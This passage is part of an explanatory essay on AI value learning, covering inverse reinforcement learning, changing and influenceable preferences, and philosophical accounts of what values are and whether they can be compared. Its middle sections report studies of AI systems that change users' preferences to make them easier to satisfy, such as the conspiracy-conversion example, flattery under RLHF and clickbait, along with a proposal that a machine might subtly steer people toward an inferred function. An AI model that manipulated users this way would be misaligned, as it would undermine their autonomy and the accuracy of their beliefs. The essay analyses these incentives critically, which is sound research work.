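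Standard IRL assumes one reward function throughout, so it pools all twenty evenings. With ten visits to each place, the Boltzmann formula implies that the person values doughnuts and the café equally. Using only the last ten evenings would imply that the café is worth 1.39 more. Neither estimate depends on which explanation is true. The second is right if the person was learning. If their tastes changed, it is right about today but wrongly makes the eight earlier doughnut dinners look like mistakes. If the machine caused the change, it would mistake the effect of its own influence for something it had discovered about the person.

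### Discovering what one likes

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose reward function never changes but who have to learn from experience what they like. In their example, a film viewer tries several genres before deciding that thrillers are best. The viewer learns how rewarding each choice was after making it, while the observer sees only the choices. The researchers point out that earlier work on people who act imperfectly assumed that a person's policy stays the same.

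The learner can be modelled in two ways. A "no-regret" learner may start badly, but their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula to a running estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth. Because the formula always gives worse actions some chance of being chosen, this learner keeps making mistakes even after learning the rewards.

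If the person is a no-regret learner, a machine observing them can assume that their latest action was the best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and there is only one state, a machine that acts on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. But it is always one step behind the person, so it cannot help them learn any faster.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee much more than this. Someone who chooses perfectly from the start counts as a no-regret learner, and perfect choices don't show how the other options rank.

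An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann learner, who keeps making mistakes. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action since the beginning, then finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. This pooled calculation gave the wrong answer after twenty evenings, but it improves with more observations. If the person keeps choosing the café four times out of five, the estimated advantage of the café rises from 0 after 20 evenings to 1.05 after 100 and 1.35 after 1,000, close to the true 1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error very probably grows only slightly faster than that, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

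The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β, and the limit on the error becomes very loose if the person hardly ever takes one of the actions. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the Q-values of actions instead of the rewards behind them, so potential shaping is still a problem. There are no experiments with people.

The proofs also assume that the viewer's love of thrillers existed before the viewer discovered it. If watching thrillers created the taste, the viewer could make the same choices and the algorithm would converge on the same answer, but the early evenings spent on romantic comedies would not have been mistakes.

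### Whose values should count?

Some changes in what people want don't seem to be discoveries about what they already valued. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while older people give more priority to emotionally meaningful relationships. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand.

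An algorithm could allow for changing values by estimating a separate reward function for each period of someone's life. This would describe the person better, but the algorithm would still need a rule for which reward function to serve. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) considers this problem for people making their own decisions. He explains that he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued.

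He proposes treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, rather like a chief executive. It uses its own beliefs about how likely each outcome is, but takes a weighted average of how much all the selves value that outcome:

U(outcome) = Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(outcome)

Uᵢ is the value that self i gives the outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Suppose someone is deciding whether to save 15 or 10 percent of their income for retirement.

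| Choice | Future self | Present self | Past self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 50, 25 and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

Saving 10 percent is the better choice if the past, present and future selves have equal weight, while saving 15 percent is better if the future self has half the weight. If the past and present selves share the remaining weight equally, the choice changes when the future self's weight passes about 37 percent.

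Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He suggests basing them on how closely each self is connected to the present one, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or because one made sacrifices that benefit the other. For example, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music and recently decided she would rather study physics. Her earlier work helped her get a university place, so she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight.

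In the pension example, the future self is far away in time and disagrees with the present self more than the past self does. Pettigrew's suggestions would therefore tend to give the future self less weight. With weights of 50 percent for the present, 30 for the past and 20 for the future, saving 10 percent scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.9.

He has a good reason for not insisting on equal weights. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either work to improve it or learn to approve of the oppression. Their past, present and future selves all value improving the society at 5. The past and present selves value learning to approve at 2, while the converted future self values it at 12. With equal weights, learning to approve scores higher, by 5.33 to 5. If the future self has a weight of only 20 percent because its values are so different, that score falls to 4, and improving the society scores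 higher.

But a low weight still gives bad values some influence, and a self who approved strongly enough of oppression could outweigh the others. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. That would work, but the person would need a separate standard for deciding which values are impermissible, and closeness to their current values isn't a good one.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) discusses Pettigrew's character Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit, because his values in retirement will be so far from his present ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should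 commit to the portraits. Burri concludes that Pettigrew's theory offers limited practical guidance, because its strictly rational part requires only that the weights a person gives to their past, present and future values add up to one.

A machine would also have trouble putting all the selves' values on the same scale. IRL measures values relative to how randomly a person chooses, which may change as they age. If the future self's scores in the pension example were really half as large, the weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent would favour saving 10 percent, by 5 to 4.75. The future self also hasn't done anything yet for the machine to observe.

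### When satisfying people means changing them

In the example of the oppressive society, the person could improve their score by adopting values that were easier to satisfy. A machine may be able to change the values of the person it works for in the same way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

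They model such situations with a dynamic reward MDP, which adds the person's state of mind, θ, to an ordinary MDP. This includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ, and the machine's action affects both the next situation and the next state of mind:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates the conspiracy content −100, but once it has made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him the content three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate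 anyone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple problems where the system can change someone's reward function once and irreversibly. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, and the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy makes the change. The system loses reward only while it is persuading the person, and it continues to benefit afterwards because they are easier to satisfy.

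Bob and Alice are invented, and evidence about real systems is less direct. Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait and to chatbots that flatter their users. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's news feeds affected the emotions they expressed in posts, though emotions are not values. They also cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarised. Becoming less polarised is closer to a change in values, but the study doesn't show that the system benefited from making people easier to satisfy.

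### Eight ways to choose a target

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the machine should maximise.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every objection they had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in their starting preferences |
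| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine must not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves the machine nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's right now, with no planning ahead | Allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait |
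| Privileged reward | That of one reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | That of every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Kanwal and Tran explain that IRL in this framework favours the early preferences people reveal in their demonstrations. A machine that infers a reward function once and then keeps maximising it is using the initial reward. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine observes him, its best policy is to keep him one. If he later changes his mind by chance, the machine will try to change it back. Observing him again may not help, since he will express the same preferences if he is still a conspiracy theorist.

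Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In another example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. He will then hate it and score his life at −10 at every step, but the machine will keep encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

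Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF to the final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get better ratings by flattering them or sounding authoritative. Planning only one step ahead removes some opportunities to influence people, but it increases the incentive to use clickbait, because users lose trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

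ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious option. The machine's policy must score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it cannot improve under any of these reward functions without making it worse under another. This protects Bob, but only because the machine does nothing. A therapy chatbot would be of little use if it had to withhold any help that the person would object to in some state of mind they could reach, however unhealthy.

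These examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every possible reward function and how its actions affect them, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance about people. The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. Suppose the machine introduces Bob to choral singing, which he expects to hate but comes to love. Many people would approve, even though the numbers could be identical to those for the conspiracy theories.

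Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is reasonable for friends, but a system trained on a person's satisfaction usually has a stronger incentive to change that person's mind than a friend does.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Kanwal and Tran proposed in January 2026 that designers should govern how AI systems shape preferences, since some influence is unavoidable. Under their plan, which they call constructive alignment, a system would try to improve a person's well-being subject to five constraints. It should avoid creating lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, and the person should endorse the overall result when looking back. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep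 their options open. Finally, there should be a limit on how far and how fast it changes their preferences:

Σ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B

Here θₜ is the person's expected preference state at time t with the system, and θₜ⁰ is what it would be under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The function d measures the distance between them, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies at each step.

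Each constraint partly makes up for gaps in the others. Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, but the rule about factual beliefs should prevent it. The limit on influence is cruder, because it measures the size of a change and not its merit. An inspiring tutor might exceed the limit while a patient propagandist stays within it. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, and they accept that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for problems like addiction. Someone therefore has to decide what kind of influence is normal before the system can measure what exceeds it.

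The proposal is a sketch, without numerical limits or experiments. The system also still has to estimate a hidden target, the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole period, from what they do and say. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further value judgements.

The person's approval doesn't settle the matter. Someone recovering from an addiction may resist treatment and be grateful for it later, but Bob also objects beforehand and approves afterwards. In Pettigrew's milder example, he is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and knows that he will get so caught up in either that he will be glad he chose it. His future gladness supports both choices equally, so it gives him no reason to prefer either.

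Approval in advance is more convincing. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for fun, so a machine that encouraged him to spend time with more frivolous friends would help him change in a way he already wants. But requiring such approval would rule out many good changes that people don't foresee or would at first resist.

The hardest cases involve no false beliefs and no clearly bad values. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values a career in conservation at 6 and expects that to continue. She values police work at 2, but training would probably make her care more about conformity, and she would then value police work at 18. Under Pettigrew's formula, she should join the police if her future self's values get more than a quarter of the weight. An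 AI careers adviser trained only on clients' eventual satisfaction would give her future self all the weight and recommend the police. She would later thank it sincerely, and might be right to, even though she wanted to work in conservation when she asked for advice.

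## What could make a claim about someone's values true?

If an AI careers adviser tells Aneri that she would rather work in conservation than join the police, some fact has to make that claim true or false. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several candidates for that fact. The candidates differ in how much a person's behaviour could reveal about them, and in whether they always determine if such a claim is true.

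### A quantity in the brain

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts. It cites neuroscience studies as overwhelming evidence that much of human motivation depends on calculations in "a basic currency of subjective value". If so, Aneri's brain might assign a number to each career.

De Font-Reaulx also argues that IRL confuses two such numbers. Reward is how good or bad an outcome is for the person in itself. Value also includes what the person expects the outcome to lead to:

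V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the reward of outcome o. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of a later outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs.

In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu jab. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the jab cuts her risk from 15 to 5 percent. Being vaccinated then has a value of 10, although she finds nothing rewarding about it. An IRL algorithm might instead infer that being vaccinated has a reward of 10. It would predict her visits to the clinic correctly but fail to identify why she goes. A machine acting on that reward would still take her for a jab in a year when the vaccine didn't work, and nothing in that reward would lead it to keep her away from a colleague with flu.

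This is a fair criticism of how people often use IRL, but less so of its mathematics. A Markov decision process already separates the reward R from the total value Q, so if flu is one of the states, an algorithm can assign the −100 to flu. But as with potential shaping, Miriam's visits fit both explanations. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see what she does when the vaccine doesn't work.

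Knowing why people value things also helps a machine predict values it has never observed anyone act on. De Font-Reaulx, for example, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values their health.

Finding a quantity in the brain that measures reward wouldn't settle whether it is what the person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers use "reward" for what is desirable in itself, for a biological signal that promotes learning, and for what is merely useful for reaching something else. A learning signal could be strong at the door of the doughnut shop even if the person would rather have gone to the café. They also note that people can act out of habit without their brains explicitly representing any values, so for some behaviour there may be no such quantity.

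### What people would choose, and what they would choose if they knew more

Another candidate is the person's dispositions to choose. These are the easiest to learn from behaviour, if an observer can see the person in enough situations. But the person who books the café from the office and then picks doughnuts at the door has both dispositions. If values are nothing more than dispositions, neither is a mistake, so a machine that learned all of someone's dispositions could only imitate that person.

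Mistakes are possible again if the ground truth is what someone would want after learning more and thinking carefully. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health. Suppose they get a reward of 3 from smoking, a serious illness would be worth −100, and smoking raises their risk of it by 15 percentage points. Smoking has a value of 3 given their beliefs and 3 − 15 = −12 given the facts. Their rewards are the same in both calculations, so the distinction between reward and value gives a clear meaning to "what they would want if they knew". De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should go by what the smoker wants now or by what they would want with accurate beliefs.

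An observer can test a single correction of this kind by telling the smoker about the risk and seeing whether they quit, but nobody can observe the fully informed version of a person. Some information also changes what people find rewarding, as police training might for Aneri, in which case there is no fixed set of rewards to combine with the right beliefs. Even perfect information may not settle what someone values, as with Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

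### The interpretation that makes best sense of someone

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses this thought experiment to ask what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another.

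Lewis answers that a set of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's if it more or less conforms to the principles of common-sense psychology. He lists six principles, several of them about language. Two of them are especially relevant to values:

- **Rationalisation.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.
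- **Charity.** Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, with allowances for his different life. In Lewis's more careful version, Karl and the interpreter have roughly the same basic values and want different things mainly because they believe different things. The match is only rough because upbringing also matters, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

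Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis draws on, emphasised language more. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter cannot know a speaker's beliefs in detail beforehand, so must work out beliefs and meanings together. He also looked for an interpretation that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis preferred to start from all of Karl's behaviour, of which speech is only one part, and work out what his words mean afterwards.

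These principles play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Rationalisation and charity rule out, for example, the explanation that the person walking home always seeks the food they hate most. For Lewis, the principles are part of what the word "desire" means, not just guesses about Karl. His theory is therefore compatible with the impossibility result, which shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone values. Behaviour and the meaning of "value" might determine it together.

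Lewis accepted that it sometimes won't. If no interpretation satisfies every principle, different compromises can give different answers. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example, and the person who books the café and then eats doughnuts may be another. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. If anyone proved this, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

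In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If facts about other people help to determine what Karl wants, even a complete record of his own behaviour would omit some of the relevant facts.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable by a particular method. We treat someone as rational, work out what they ought to believe and want in their position, and predict that they will act accordingly. The wants we attribute to them begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

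Dennett considers the objection that this account would give beliefs and desires to anything. The lectern in his lecture room, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that this explanation doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose a "desire" to match. The log-policy reward fails for the same reason, since it only restates the policy.

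Explaining people by their desires helps us predict what they will do. Someone who overhears a woman asking her husband to bring home a bottle of wine can predict that a car will arrive with a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would need an enormous calculation to predict this, and would miss a real pattern in human behaviour. On Dennett's view, values are such patterns, so behaviour can reveal most of what there is to know about them. But because the patterns are imperfect, two interpretations of a person could be about equally good and better than any other. Dennett accepts that there would then be no fact about exactly what the person wants.

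He thinks radically different interpretations of equal merit are negligible in practice for human beings. That is plausible for wants such as comfort and survival, but value learning often requires finer detail, and asking people for that detail can create preferences they didn't have. Dennett imagines a diner who orders baked beans and is then asked how many. The diner had no number in mind, but after naming one would have an interest in getting exactly that many. Similarly, a rater who has to choose between two poems about a goldfish may have no preference until asked.

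### Moral truth, or no truth at all

Lewis's interpreter uses their own opinion of what Karl ought to want. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion might want to use those instead. Such truths would determine whether Karl's values were good, but not what his values were. A cruel person would still value cruelty even if it were objectively wrong. Behaviour would also be poor evidence of moral truth, because at best it shows what people believe is right, and Hume's gap means that what is right doesn't follow from what people believe.

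At the other extreme, there may be no facts about values until people choose. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang attributes a view like this to Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre described a young man who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay at home with his mother, and held that no reasons or values favoured either course before he chose. If every choice were like this, there would be no existing values for IRL to infer. But it is very hard to believe that people have no values concerning the scorpion in the bedroom until they choose what to do about it.

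Dennett's position is more credible. There are usually facts about what people want, but not always. The premise doesn't allow for exceptions, because a reward function gives every outcome a number.

### Does context refute the premise?

A February 2024 LessWrong post questioning value learning argues that values have no ground truth because they change with the situation. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it's your sister's bachelorette party. The post concludes that no fixed rule or reward function will hold in every case, because some further detail could always change which value applies.

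The party example doesn't rule out a fixed reward function. Such a function can take the context as an input, so it could assign leaving early a reward of 2 at an ordinary party and −10 at the sister's. Someone who acted on it would behave exactly as the post describes. The possibility of further details makes the function longer and harder to learn, but doesn't show that no such function exists.

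Values that depend on context can be hard to represent with simple reward functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of keeping a promise. A reward that depends only on the present situation cannot represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the situation includes that someone made it. A utility function that scores whole histories can represent this value, but is even harder to infer from behaviour.

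The premise has a more serious problem if, in some contexts, no fact determines what the person values. The strongest examples are choices between options that are good in very different ways.

### Two careers and an extra $1,000

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang considers someone choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. We can fill in the details so that neither seems better overall. If the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than the philosophical one.

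Suppose a function u gives each career a number, with higher numbers for better careers. L stands for law, L⁺ for law with the extra $1,000, and P for philosophy.

1. Neither L nor P is better, so u(L) = u(P).
2. L⁺ is better than L, so u(L⁺) > u(L).
3. It follows that u(L⁺) > u(P), which makes L⁺ better than P.
4. But L⁺ is not better than P.

If the three judgements are correct, no reward function can represent them, however much context it takes into account, because any choice of numbers leads to a contradiction. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang notes that it works whether "better" refers to an objective fact or only to what someone prefers.

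The careers are a problem because the person cannot rank them, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether there is a unit for measuring different goods. *Hard Choices* points out that a lifetime's achievement clearly contributes more to someone's life than apple pie does, even though no unit measures both contributions.

### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

One could reply that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, and the person doesn't know which. This is often plausible because careers are complicated, so Chang turns to a case where ignorance seems less likely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what this person could be missing, since the question is only how the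 drinks taste to them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade before the tea arrives. Chang replied that the example could use two dresses hanging side by side instead.

Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think such cases involve vagueness. If the lawyer's salary were high enough, law would clearly be better than philosophy, and if it were low enough, law would clearly be worse. Someone who thinks we just don't know which career is better has to say that, as the salary rises, one particular dollar makes the difference, even if nobody could ever find out which. On the vagueness view, there is no exact point where law becomes better, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else.

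Many philosophers conclude that the careers are incomparable. Chang argues instead that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her argument begins by assuming that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he was clearly more creative. If a small change in one respect can never make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

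Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it would be wrong to conclude that a single grain is a heap. The objection is strong because Chang's argument has the same form. But it counts only against the claim that the careers are on a par, which the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on.

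Whether the careers are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case makes little difference to the premise, because in each case no fact gives each career one exact number. The premise holds only if an exact ranking already exists and the person doesn't know it, and then something must make that ranking true. A common currency in the brain could do so if the brain gave each career a definite and reasonably stable number. The other candidates are less promising, because if someone's dispositions, their considered judgement and the best interpretation of that person all fail to rank the two careers, it is unclear what a hidden ranking would consist of.

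Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. They give the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

### What an algorithm would make of it

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the argument to machines. An AI system that combines several objectives into one score treats any two options as either ranked or exactly equal, so it can never identify a choice as hard in this sense. A system trained on people's choices has a further problem, because the same choice can come about in different ways. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, had no preference and picked arbitrarily, or started without a preference and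 formed one by thinking about it.

Wang concludes that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, or from uncertainty about which is better. That seems slightly too pessimistic about equally good options. Suppose a restaurant offers a diner two desserts at a time, over many evenings. The diner chooses apple pie with cream over plain pie 95 percent of the time, but chooses lemon sorbet over either kind of pie only about half the time. If the diner found sorbet and plain pie equally good, they should usually have chosen pie with cream over sorbet. Repeated choices could therefore be evidence against equality. They couldn't rule out uncertainty, because a diner who was unsure which dessert they liked better might choose in the same way.

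An algorithm that fits one Boltzmann chooser to equal numbers of these choices would predict that the diner would choose pie with cream over plain pie 79 percent of the time, pie with cream over sorbet 66 percent, and sorbet over plain pie 66 percent. All three figures are wrong, and a machine that relied on them would serve sorbet instead of plain pie, and pie with cream instead of sorbet, as if the diner had a clear ranking of all three.

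A more cautious algorithm could list every option that no other option beats in all respects. But such a list leaves out rankings that people have. Wang points out that it could contain both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

Wang suggests using several reward functions instead, each weighing the objectives in a different but acceptable way. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury that cannot agree. Suppose law scores 8 for pay and 5 for interest, while philosophy scores 4 and 9. The extra $1,000 raises law's pay score to 8.2, and any weight on pay from 40 to 60 percent is acceptable.

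| Weight on pay | Law | Law with $1,000 more | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.20 | 6.28 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 6.80 | 6.92 | 6.00 |

The better-paid legal career beats the original at every acceptable weight, but neither legal career beats philosophy at all of them. A single number per career could not represent this pattern. A range of scores for each career wouldn't be enough either, because the two legal careers' ranges overlap (6.20 to 6.80 and 6.28 to 6.92) and so don't show that the better-paid one scores higher at every acceptable weight.

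Someone still has to decide which weights are acceptable, and a person's choice of career reveals little about that. Sartre's young man may find it acceptable either to fight for France or to stay with his mother, think for weeks and then come to care more about fighting. In Wang's view, he would have remade himself by deliberating. An algorithm that observed only his enlistment would infer that he had always cared more about fighting, though he came to do so only as he made up his mind.

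## How could a machine learn values without assuming one true answer?

Many useful machines only need narrow value learning, which means learning the goal of a particular task. If a person asks for a table at the café at seven, the machine has to work out what the request involves, such as booking for today and checking that the café is open. It doesn't need to know whether the person would rather be a lawyer or a philosopher. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 post, Rohin Shah describes a much larger project, which aims for a utility function (here, a score for whole histories of events) that captures everything people care about. A machine that maximised this function could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

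Narrow value learning works well when a task has limited effects and the user can tell whether the machine has done it properly. People also have to be willing to trade the relevant goods against each other, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning unsuitable where they are not. Route planning qualifies because most drivers will accept a few extra minutes to avoid a bad road. A designer who takes this approach no longer assumes that one reward function covers a person's whole life, but still assumes that the task has a definite goal, so the machine has made a mistake if the user doesn't get what they asked for.

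This test fails when someone's requests conflict. Suppose that before leaving the office, the person walking home asked the machine to book a café, then reached the door of the doughnut shop and asked it to cancel the booking. Each request is clear, but neither determines which one the machine should follow. Broader jobs, such as managing someone's money for thirty years, involve many conflicts like this, and by the time the user can judge the result, it may be too late to change it.

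Ambitious value learning would settle such conflicts if there were a true utility function to learn. Shah's post supposes that researchers have unlimited data and can watch a person in simulated environments with fake memories. A commenter objected that someone with different memories would be a different person with different values. Shah replied that, if so, the search for a true utility function was doomed, along with any other plan in which a machine maximises expected utility. He also suggested avoiding the word "true" by ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best, and aiming for a utility function that makes it optimal. Another commenter found "best" just as obscure. The suggestion also requires a sequence that is at least as good as every other, which may not exist if some options are incomparable.

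### Building a utility function from pieces

Armstrong proposes constructing a utility function instead of looking for a finished one. He starts with partial preferences, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the mental model the person is using at the time. The machine would collect a huge number of these, including ones the person would have in situations they have never faced. It would sort them into preferences about the world, preferences about what kind of person to be, and meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It would then combine them into one utility function for that person at that time, using the meta-preferences to adjust the weights of the rest.

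The procedure can correct some false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected, the machine would count happiness and respect as their preferences. It would steer them away if the relationship would bring neither.

But the combined function depends on how the designer combines the pieces. Suppose that, at the shop door, a person's craving for doughnuts has a strength of 6 and their wish to be healthy, which favours the café, has a strength of 4. The person also wishes that cravings influenced them less. If the designer halves the weight of cravings to reflect this wish, the café wins by 4 to 3. If the designer reduces it by only a quarter, doughnuts win by 4.5 to 4. The facts about the person are the same in both cases, and the person has never had a view about how much less cravings should influence them.

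Armstrong therefore gives up the assumption that the reward function exists before anyone infers it. A machine can still be wrong about a person's partial preferences, since whether someone makes a particular comparison in their head is a fact about them. The combined function only has to be adequate, which mainly means respecting the person's meta-preferences and avoiding disasters. In one such disaster, a machine might abolish human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people have partial preferences that clearly rule out a life of total loneliness, and Armstrong argues that a very intelligent machine would recognise this as easily as we do. His argument gives some reassurance about obvious disasters, but it doesn't help to choose between the two designers.

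People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if someone were told their true preferences, they would probably insist that their preferences were slightly different. He suggests that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. This would remove one of the few remaining checks on the function, whether the person recognises it as theirs.

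*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the proposal but objects that it has too many parts designed by hand. In fields such as image recognition, that approach lost out to larger models and more computing power. A more worrying objection is that people often give advice on how to reason about their preferences that would be disastrous for a machine to follow.

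According to the critique, a machine trained only to predict people may also not find their values at all, because it predicts better by modelling them in finer detail. "Healthy" is a coarse description that doesn't mention particular cells or organs. Someone who wants to be healthy might welcome an artificial heart, while someone who wants to keep their body as it is would refuse one. A commenter replied that the machine could work out every reasonable interpretation of what someone wants, invent cases where they conflict, and ask the person about them. The critic answered that people contradict themselves about situations far from everyday life. The experiments on prices and choices suggest that people also do this about mugs and keyboards, so asking questions is unlikely to be enough on its own.

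### Settling whose stakes are higher

Even if two people each had a complete utility function, there might be no fact about whose preferences were stronger, and IRL provides no common scale for comparing them. In *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Narens and Skyrms (2018) suggest that people create a common scale by adjusting to each other, and may then mistake it for one they discovered.

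Their example is a couple, Adam and Eve, who want whoever minds less to wash the dishes. Adam compares how much is at stake for each of them:

a = (u(best for Eve) − u(worst for Eve)) / (u(best for Adam) − u(worst for Adam))

Here u is Adam's scoring of outcomes for both of them. Eve's own scoring gives her an estimate e of the same ratio. If the only question is who washes up, a ratio above 1 means that Eve minds more and Adam should do it.

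Suppose Adam's estimate is 0.4 and Eve's is 1.9, so each thinks the other should wash up. They then talk in rounds. In Narens and Skyrms's illustration, Adam's estimate moves towards Eve's by one eighth of the gap in each round, and hers moves towards his by two eighths, so the gap shrinks to five eighths of its previous size. The table also shows what happens if they swap step sizes.

| Round | Adam (moves 1/8) | Eve (moves 2/8) | Adam (moves 2/8) | Eve (moves 1/8) |
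|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
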